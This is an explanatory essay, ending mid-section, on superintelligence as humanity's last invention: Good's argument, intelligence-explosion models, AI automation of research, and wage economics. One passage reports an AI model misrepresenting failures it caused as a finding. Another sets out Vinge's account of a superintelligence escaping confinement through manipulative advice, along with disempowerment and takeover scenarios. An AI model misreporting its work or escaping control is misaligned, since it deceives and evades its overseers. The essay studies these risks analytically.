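# Superintelligence as humanity's last invention and what would become of the human role

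## What is being asked, and the terms needed to discuss it

A superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who called it an "ultraintelligent machine", argued that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it stayed under control. If Good was right, the question about the human role is what, if anything, people would still be needed for, and what would become of their influence, purpose and sense of who they are.

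Economists, political theorists, psychologists and philosophers have each studied part of this question, and they do not always mean the same thing by it. Some of their disagreements are about the future, while others come from terms with several meanings, most of all "the human role".

### Superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives a widely used definition of superintelligence, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition covers a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, whether or not it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one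 person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

The phrase "practically every" separates superintelligence from systems that beat people only at a limited set of tasks. IEEE's reference entry *Hyper intelligence* uses "virtually all" for the same purpose. An entry on the forum LessWrong makes the threshold more exact. It grades a machine's performance within one domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where optimal means that nothing better is possible. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The optimal grade covers cases like noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a careful human because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw.

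By this standard, neither a chess program nor a program that only diagnoses disease is a superintelligence, however well it performs. But a machine can fall far short of this standard and still change what people need from a particular profession.

### Being needed, having status, having an identity

Suppose a machine now makes better diagnoses than a general physician. Recent results make this plausible. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the cost of each further test. Park's *Better than a Doctor* (2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a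 set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of this test, with 21 physicians, for cutting the doctors off from textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. The newer figures only partly address that complaint. A wide gap remained once the doctors could look things up, but Park, citing the technology site TechCrunch, writes that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

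Suppose that study comes out in the machine's favour. What has the physician lost?

The human role here means the work, decisions and care that would go undone, or be done worse, without people. We can test for it by imagining the doctor gone and asking what would get worse. The diagnoses would be just as good, but the physical examinations might suffer, and so might the conversation with an 80-year-old man about whether an operation is worth the months of recovery. A machine can therefore replace her in one part of her job while she is still needed for others. Law can also create a need. If every diagnosis requires a licensed doctor's signature, the clinic needs her even if its patients would be no worse off without her.

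Status is a person's or group's social, political or legal standing relative to others. The physician may keep her title, her salary and the neighbours who ask her for medical advice long after the machine has taken over diagnosis, somewhat as constitutional monarchs keep their standing without governing. She can also lose status while the clinic needs her more than ever to examine patients and catch the machine's mistakes, if patients come to see her as the machine's assistant and the clinic pays her as one.

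*Moral* status, by contrast, is how much a being's interests count for their own sake. It doesn't depend on usefulness. A newborn has moral status despite doing no work, and the physician would keep all of hers if she lost her job.

Identity, in the social sense, means what people take themselves to be. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written after AI systems had begun to solve famous mathematical problems, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that nobody will need him to prove a theorem again. Any he did prove would be for enjoyment or edification, which still gives him a reason to carry on. This is one person's forecast about himself, though, and his career is already made. His thirteen-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician, she had maybe two weeks left. An identity that someone already has may well outlast the need that formed it, but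 it is less clear how a young person would acquire the same identity once the need is gone.

Philosophers also use "identity" to mean whatever makes a later being the same person as an earlier one, usually called personal identity. A machine that outperforms the physician doesn't threaten her personal identity, but if she alters her own brain to keep up, the question arises whether she would still be the same person.

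### Four outcomes that writers discuss

Most writing about life after superintelligence has one of four outcomes in view. They can overlap, and one may lead to another.

In the gentlest case, people are **provided for but not needed**. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this relative disempowerment. The labour share, the fraction of a country's income that pays for work instead of going to owners of capital, drifts towards zero, but people stay well off because they own capital or receive government transfers or a universal basic income. The physician still has a comfortable income but no longer has any patients. Bostrom calls the limiting case, where human effort serves no practical purpose at all, a post-instrumental world.

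Kulveit and colleagues do not consider relative disempowerment a good outcome. They argue that even if living standards never fell, people would have lost the ability to direct the economy's resources towards ends of their own choosing. That is already a case of the next outcome, in which **people lose influence**. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states cannot run without human labour and thought. They think the second reason is easy to miss because it has always been present. A health service that could quickly replace its doctors, for example, would have much less reason to listen to them when they might strike. The most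 extreme outcome is absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, the process may stop partway. The point about bargaining power seems to hold even then, because it depends on how replaceable people are and not on how fast they became so. Optimists and pessimists here disagree mostly about whether people without influence can continue to be provided for, for example whether anyone would keep paying the physician after they no longer needed anything from her.

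**People might also change themselves.** According to an entry on the EA Forum, an intellect far beyond any present human's might be biological, produced by genetic engineering or some other modification. Writers call a being posthuman if it descends from humans, or is continuous with them, and has capacities far beyond any present human's. A physician with a vastly enlarged memory might diagnose as well as the machine, and her patients might need her again. Whether she would still be the same person is a hard question about personal identity.

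Finally, **successors might replace people**. Bostrom wrote in a piece for the website Edge that biological brains might cease to be "the predominant nexus of Earthly intelligence". An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Artificial minds are also easy to copy, and each copy can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated, whereas every new physician has to go through medical school. This is a forecast about where the thinking will happen. Successionism is the further claim that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to take humanity's place, and a person can accept the forecast while rejecting the claim. Much would then depend on whether the successors have experiences, because otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves that question open.

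### Two senses of "reference class"

Whether replacement would be a disaster depends partly on the "reference class" in the evaluative sense, meaning the group whose fortunes decide whether the future has gone well. People who agree on all the facts may call the diagnostic machine a great success if they judge it by what happens to patients, or a disaster if they judge it by what happens to physicians. Similarly, a future full of thriving artificial minds but without humans is an extinction if the reference class is biological humans, but it might count as a continuation if the class is all minds that can think and feel.

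The statistical sense is older and more familiar. A physician estimates a patient's chance of surviving an illness by picking a group of similar patients and looking at how many survived, and her estimate depends on the group she picks. Some philosophers apply the same method to their own existence, treating themselves as a random draw from some class of observers and asking what they can infer from their position in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred billion humans ever live and that artificial minds eventually number a hundred trillion. If the class includes both, the chance that a random member is human is about one in a thousand, and finding oneself human looks like a surprise that needs explaining. If the class includes only humans, every member is human, so finding oneself human needs no explanation.

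The two senses are distinct, because someone could hold that artificial minds matter morally as much as people do and still deny that a human should reason as though she might have been one of them.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Present systems are strong in mathematics and software but much less reliable at whole pieces of paid work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematical problems, and in 2026 AI settled questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model can run loosely defined engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to a job. It uses 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, game development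 and data analysis, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's result at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects that meet this standard. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% by mid-2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, roughly double the score of any other model in its table. The best reported score therefore rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, but more than half of the projects still fell short of the professional standard.

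Even a perfect score would not mean that whole jobs had disappeared. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and come with all the necessary information, so success would shift workers towards delegating and checking. Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work and projects that require human interaction, which make up much of a physician's day.

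The failures are also uneven. The Center for AI Safety found that projects which took humans longer were no harder for the models, which could not transcribe music but did hours' worth of coding in minutes. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the models on its own office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two met 65% of the standard for employees, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November, and none of them met the standard either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Ethan Mollick's label for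 that model, "jagged AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human ability in every area, and a superintelligence would not have the gaps that "jagged" describes.

### Why the evidence has to be indirect

Nobody has observed a society living alongside a superintelligence, and a system that succeeds on two-fifths of freelance projects is a poor substitute for one that succeeds on everything, so we have to use other kinds of evidence. Good's argument is a deduction, only as strong as its premises. Economic models can show what would happen to the physician's wages if machines could do every task, given assumptions about costs and ownership that the modeller chooses, and political theories do something similar for her influence over the state. Chess, Go and now mathematics are the closest we have to direct observation. Machines overtook the best people in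 these fields and people carried on, but the rest of the world still needed those people for other things. Studies of people who live without needed work are limited in a similar way, because their subjects live among others who do work. Experiments and surveys record how people see themselves beside capable machines today, which may be a bad guide to how they would feel beside much better ones. Measurement alone could not settle questions about purpose, altering oneself, successors and which minds to count oneself among, so writers on these questions rely on thought experiments, moral argument and probability theory.

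## The argument that a superintelligence would end the need for human inventors

### What Good wrote

Good published a first version of his argument in 1962, three years before the famous one, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short chapter in the collection *The Scientist Speculates*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a few per cent more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively from that point, meaning faster than it ever had, and he wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

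Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, machines would be superb at retrieving information and would quickly produce music and poetry, mostly uninspired, but any explosion in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. The chapter ends with a bracketed note signed "A. Ed.", presumably by one of Good's fellow editors, whom the Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* page names as A. J. Mayne and John Maynard Smith. This editor was less sure, and suggested that some problems might resist even a very good machine for a long time. Human scientists might also keep an advantage where the useful clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks weak, but the point about experience doesn't depend on it.

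Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, stated the argument in general form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

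Later writers have often misquoted or miscited the paper. It appeared in the book series *Advances in Computers*, but a University of Cambridge text, reposted in Afflictor's *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make*, places it in New Scientist. Leaving out the condition is a more serious mistake. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) and a technical paper on the intelligence explosion by the AI theorist Yudkowsky both end the quotation at "ever make". Good partly invited this, because he did not repeat the condition when he forecast that people would probably build the machine within the twentieth century and that it would be their last invention. That forecast appears in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

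Good's condition is also strange because he expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it. The machine would therefore have to be fairly obedient before anyone knew how to make it obey.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he may have lost faith in this later. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes a biography that Good wrote about himself, in the third person, when he received a Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton,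 Good's assistant and friend for thirty years. The award-giver's own profile, IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, does not mention any change of mind, so the story rests on Barrat's transcription of one document. It seems at least moderately credible, because the passage is specific and repeats a line from the 1965 paper's abstract. In the passage, Good doubts that people would stay in control, but he does not retract his claim that there would be an intelligence explosion.

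### The premises

Good's paragraph is very compressed. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one.
3. The better machine could do the same again, and the process would go far and fast.
4. Whatever people need someone to invent, inventing it is intellectual work.
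5. The machine stays under control and works on what people want.

The conclusion is that people need not invent anything more.

The conclusion doesn't require an intelligence explosion, though that is the best-known part of the argument. A machine that invents better than any person makes human inventors unnecessary even if it never designs a successor. The explosion matters because it might produce such a machine if people can only build one that does research about as well as they do. Each machine would design a better one, and the speed of this feedback loop would determine how much warning people get.

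Good gave little support for his claim that people could build an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat quotes his reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good guessed that if people could build such a machine at all, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. Human brains prove that matter can be arranged to think as well as a human, but not that it can be arranged to think much better. In a footnote to the 1962 chapter, Good himself wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organization, much as companies and countries can grow too large. He preferred more mundane explanations for the limits on human brains, such as the risk of becoming top-heavy. The dates he forecast for the machine, 1978 and the end of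 the twentieth century, both passed without it, though this casts more doubt on his forecasting than on whether the machine is possible.

An ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine almost by definition, because a machine that was worse than people at designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent. But the definition leaves open whether anyone can build an ultraintelligent machine in the first place. Even with a design for the better machine, making it would take chips, factories and electricity.

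Good assumed that the process of machines designing better machines would go far and fast. In 1962 he noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with something better, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He did not consider that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which is the subject of most of the later debate.

Inventing involves physical work as well as ideas. A chemist trying to make a better battery also mixes compounds, waits for cells to degrade and finds that one of them catches fire. A superintelligence would have to do these things too, using robots or people. Those people would be working as technicians, not inventors. The 1962 editor's point about experience leads to a similar conclusion. If nobody can judge a new food or a new painkiller without tasting it or being in pain, the machine would need people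 to report what they feel, and it could presumably get those reports by asking.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's claim, including the condition that the machine stay under control, but thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also thought people could not confine it, and compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge expected built-in rules to fail as well, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer machines without them.

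The argument about the locked house assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. A machine may not want to, and the dispute about control is mostly about whether it would. The argument from competition is harder to answer because it only requires an assumption about what the machines' owners want. It is also close to the reason Good reportedly gave in 1998. If Vinge is right, people might still stop inventing, but only because machines would invent for their own purposes.

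### Need not, cannot usefully, will not

If all the premises hold, people would no longer need to invent, in the sense that they would get everything they want from invention without doing it themselves. Better batteries, for example, would still be developed if human chemists stopped working on them.

Even if a superintelligence were better at inventing than any human, a human inventor could still be useful. Her ideas would add nothing only if machine time were plentiful enough, and Good's definition doesn't specify how many machines there are or what an hour of their time costs, only how well the machine thinks. If the machines are all working on fusion reactors and none on batteries, she could design a battery that the world would otherwise lack. Economists study the same question for work in general, where it bears on wages.

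Ending the need for human inventors also would not necessarily mean that people stop inventing. Aaronson expects to keep doing mathematics for enjoyment, and the chemist might continue because she doesn't trust the machine. People could also stop inventing too early because the machines seem good enough, and then lose the skill while they still need it.

Even with a superintelligence, people might still need to invent an independent way to check its advice if they know how to control the machine only because it told them. A second machine could help, but then somebody would have to check that one too. Good's condition is satisfied only if people can trust the machine's advice, and he did not address whether they could.

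### Chalmers's stricter version

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) so that readers could see where it might fail. He uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one whose intelligence exceeds that human's by at least as much as the human's exceeds a mouse's. Chalmers argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" can mean centuries, and "soon after" can mean decades. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest stops systems from using their capacities.

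The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step with a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first, and the result is an intelligence explosion. Now suppose that the percentage gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines keep improving, but the total gain never reaches 22%, so there is no explosion.

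Chalmers also saw that the argument does not need a single scale of intelligence, which many people doubt exists. It works with any capacity if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with even more, and also improves the other abilities that people care about. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. This makes the argument easier to test, because we can look at how AI progressed in the past when people put more research into it.

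### A model of the feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought put the question in terms of software efficiency, roughly how much AI work a given set of chips can do. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research effort ever spent on the problem) doubles.

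Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling efficiency again requires cumulative research input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

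If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though machines are still improving machines. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 17 months | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
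| 0.7 | 1.35 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 3.6 months | 2 days | 1.3 years |

At r = 1.2, the times add up to about 55 months however many doublings we include. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite in under five years, which is impossible. At some point r has to fall as the available improvements run out, so the outcome depends on how far progress gets before r drops below 1. The figures at r = 0.4, such as 9,000 years, are also unrealistic, because people would keep adding chips in the meantime. They mean only that the loop by itself would contribute almost nothing.

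Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly efficiency had improved in computer vision and other kinds of software as research effort grew, and judged it plausible that r is above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The ends of that range are the extremes in the table, from a loop that dies out to one that gains a thousandfold in fifteen months. Davidson and Houlden guessed that there was about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Those probabilities depend heavily on judgement. The past data also come from human researchers who had more chips every year, while the model assumes no growth in chips.

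### Experiments, compute and harder ideas

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a large training run can take months no matter how clever the researcher is. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for their turn to run experiments.

One reply is that AI systems would need fewer and smaller experiments, because they would choose them better and learn more from each one. Software that is twice as efficient can also train an equally good model in half the time, but a lab that uses the gain to finish sooner does not also get a better model from that run. Training time probably slows the self-improvement loop rather than stopping it, at least until training runs become the slowest step.

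A more serious objection is the shortage of computing power. Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally for research, so that doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies the research input by only about 1.41, the square root of 2. With r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.26 times as long as the one before, so progress would slow down rather than explode. One reply is that better software also makes experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if the only informative experiments are ones near the size of the best current models, because that size keeps growing.

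*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for compute. In their basic model the two were good substitutes, which favours an explosion. When they assumed that experiments have to keep up with the size of frontier models, the two became complements, so that extra labour is worth little without extra compute. The result depends on this assumption about what researchers need to test, and data from four companies can't show which version is right.

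Ideas may also be getting harder to find. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years.

This objection is less damaging than it first appears, because r already includes it. The factor 2^(1/r) measures how much harder each doubling becomes. The chip figures imply an r of nearly 5, since chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the period while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Ideas got much harder to find, but the returns would still have been high enough for an explosion if the chips had been doing the research. For the economy as a whole, though, Bloom and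 colleagues' estimates imply an r of only about 0.3. Good's claim was about every invention that people need, and AI software may well improve explosively while batteries and medicines don't, or do so only later, when the improved AI is applied to them.

### AI research in 2026

Vinge described a scenario in which the intelligence explosion never comes. Engineers would fail to automate the design work behind further improvements, progress would level off, and people would be left with very powerful hardware that nobody could improve. He thought it would probably look like a golden age. As late as October 2025, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that no existing architecture showed a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. Since then, AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

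The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents.

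These figures bear on the model's other assumption, that AI does all the research, rather than measuring r. AI clearly doesn't do all of it yet. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. At 95% it would go twenty times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when the last human tasks disappear, so a company could automate a large share of its research and see only a modest change in pace. An earlier report of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, makes the similar point that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. In that report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Udinmwen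 (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

Other measures are more favorable but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated a fourfold gain in output. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) find that the relevant abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete at a given success rate. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's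 estimates with the new company data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI's agents handled in practice and 41 times those that Google's handled. Some gap is expected because benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, but one this large is a good reason not to use benchmark charts to predict the date of an intelligence explosion.

The evidence on compute from inside the companies is mixed. In its September report, OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August as researchers used agents more, but OpenAI's compute supply had also grown a good deal since 2025, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

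Later that month, security restrictions at OpenAI cut the computing power going to its most advanced models. Within a week, researchers had moved other work onto the freed chips and made up about 85% of the decline. They evidently had experiments waiting, which suggests that chips are scarce. However, when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers consider the agents worth a substantial share of either.

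Faster research would not necessarily change the rest of the world at the same speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has its effects only as people and organizations adopt it and rearrange their work around it, which took decades with electricity. This seems right, but slow adoption would do less to preserve the role of human inventors than it might seem. If a new battery needs ten years of safety tests and factory conversions, it needs them whether a human or an AI designed it, and testers, regulators and factory managers would do that work, not inventors.

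For inventors, how easily someone can check the work may matter more. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but much of a chemist's work is harder to check. She has to decide which problem is worth five years, and nobody can tell whether she chose well until long afterwards. If machines are much worse at such decisions, they could solve most of the problems while people still choose which ones to work on, which is roughly how OpenAI describes its own laboratory. Good's definition requires a machine that is far better than people at choosing problems as well.

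## Economic models of human work when machines can do every task

A chemist whose ideas are worse than a machine's can still be worth employing if machine time is scarce. Economists apply the same reasoning to all kinds of work, using the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

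Suppose that in an hour a machine can read 100 medical scans or write 50 letters explaining results to patients, while a radiologist can read 2 scans or write 10 letters. Writing a letter takes the machine as long as reading two scans, but takes the radiologist only as long as reading a fifth of one. If she spends an hour writing letters, she reads 2 fewer scans but saves the machine 12 minutes, in which it can read 20, so the clinic gains 18 scans. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the extreme version, in which superhuman machines are to people as people are to ants. Even then, people might have something to trade, because the machines could always use their time for something else.

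### The ceiling on wages

Comparative advantage gives the clinic a reason to hire the radiologist, but it doesn't determine her wage. If machine time costs $2.50 an hour, the 12 minutes of it that she saves by working for an hour are worth 50 cents. The clinic will not pay her more than that for the hour unless patients want letters from a human. If chips were so scarce that machine time cost $250 an hour, her hour would be worth $50. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, which also uses a radiologist as its example, concedes that the principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

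A wage of fifty cents might be plenty if automation made food and housing almost free, but it might also be too little to live on. A critic of the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that "comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat". Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages could fall below what it costs to keep a person alive because some essential inputs, such as land, are hard to expand. As machines multiply on a fixed amount of land, each additional worker, whether human or machine, adds less.

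### Leontief's horses

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of people in production would shrink as the role of horses had when tractors arrived. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but once their work was worth less than their feed, farmers stopped breeding replacements. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep far fewer horses for entertainment, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

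The comparison with horses holds for the price of labour, but less well for incomes, because people can own assets. A family with enough shares, land or pension savings could live on the income from them after machines replaced its labour. But many people own little besides their ability to work. People can also vote for a share of the proceeds, though whether their votes would still have power is a question for political theory.

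Another common but seemingly weaker reply is that companies will need people to have money because people are their customers. Companies as a group would lose sales if workers had no income, but no single company gains by giving its customers the money to buy its products. Owners of machines could also sell to one another.

Horses were also bad at learning new jobs, whereas displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices. That difference has mattered a great deal so far, but it stops mattering if machines can do the new jobs too, as in the models below.

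### Restrepo's economy of computing power

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, built the ceiling on wages into a model of the whole economy. In *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), he assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, controlling machinery where the work is physical. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls such AI "AGI", but he means something broader than a machine with human-level intellect.

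He then distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stall, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size while the economy grows. Producing food and energy is bottleneck work, while crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

If people did all the farming and machines did everything else, machine output would grow every year while food output didn't, so food prices would rise until it was worth using computing to farm. The same would happen with every other bottleneck. This is why Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee people any essential work. When one trading partner is vastly larger, it ends up producing some of everything, and its costs set the prices.

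At that point an hour of human work is worth the computing it saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed for the most computing-intensive task the worker can do

For the radiologist, that task is writing letters, and the formula gives 50 cents. Supplementary work that machines never take over pays less than the formula gives, because at a higher wage it would be worth automating. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. He calls this a possibility, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, since people would keep the work only because their pay was too low to justify automating it.

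Wages in this model need not fall as computing grows, but they become a negligible share of total income. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing to do everyone's work, and each unit produces $1 billion a year. If the economy has 100 units of computing, workers earn $100 billion, half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, workers still earn $100 billion, but total income is $10 trillion, so the labour share is 1%.

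It is hard to say how soon this could happen. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. By these estimates, eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the world's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to catch up. The comparison is crude because good software might do a person's job with much less computing than a brain uses.

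Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce exactly what they used to. If the economy already uses everyone efficiently, this move can't increase total output, so those workers must have been contributing at least as much outside the zone.

The proof has two important limits. First, the zone would need land and minerals, and people would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that people's combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, because people own the resources too. People who rent may not share in that gain. Second, the proof compares AGI with an economy that has no computing, not with today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, therefore consider the benefit to workers "much less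 assured".

### Whether the hard tasks run out

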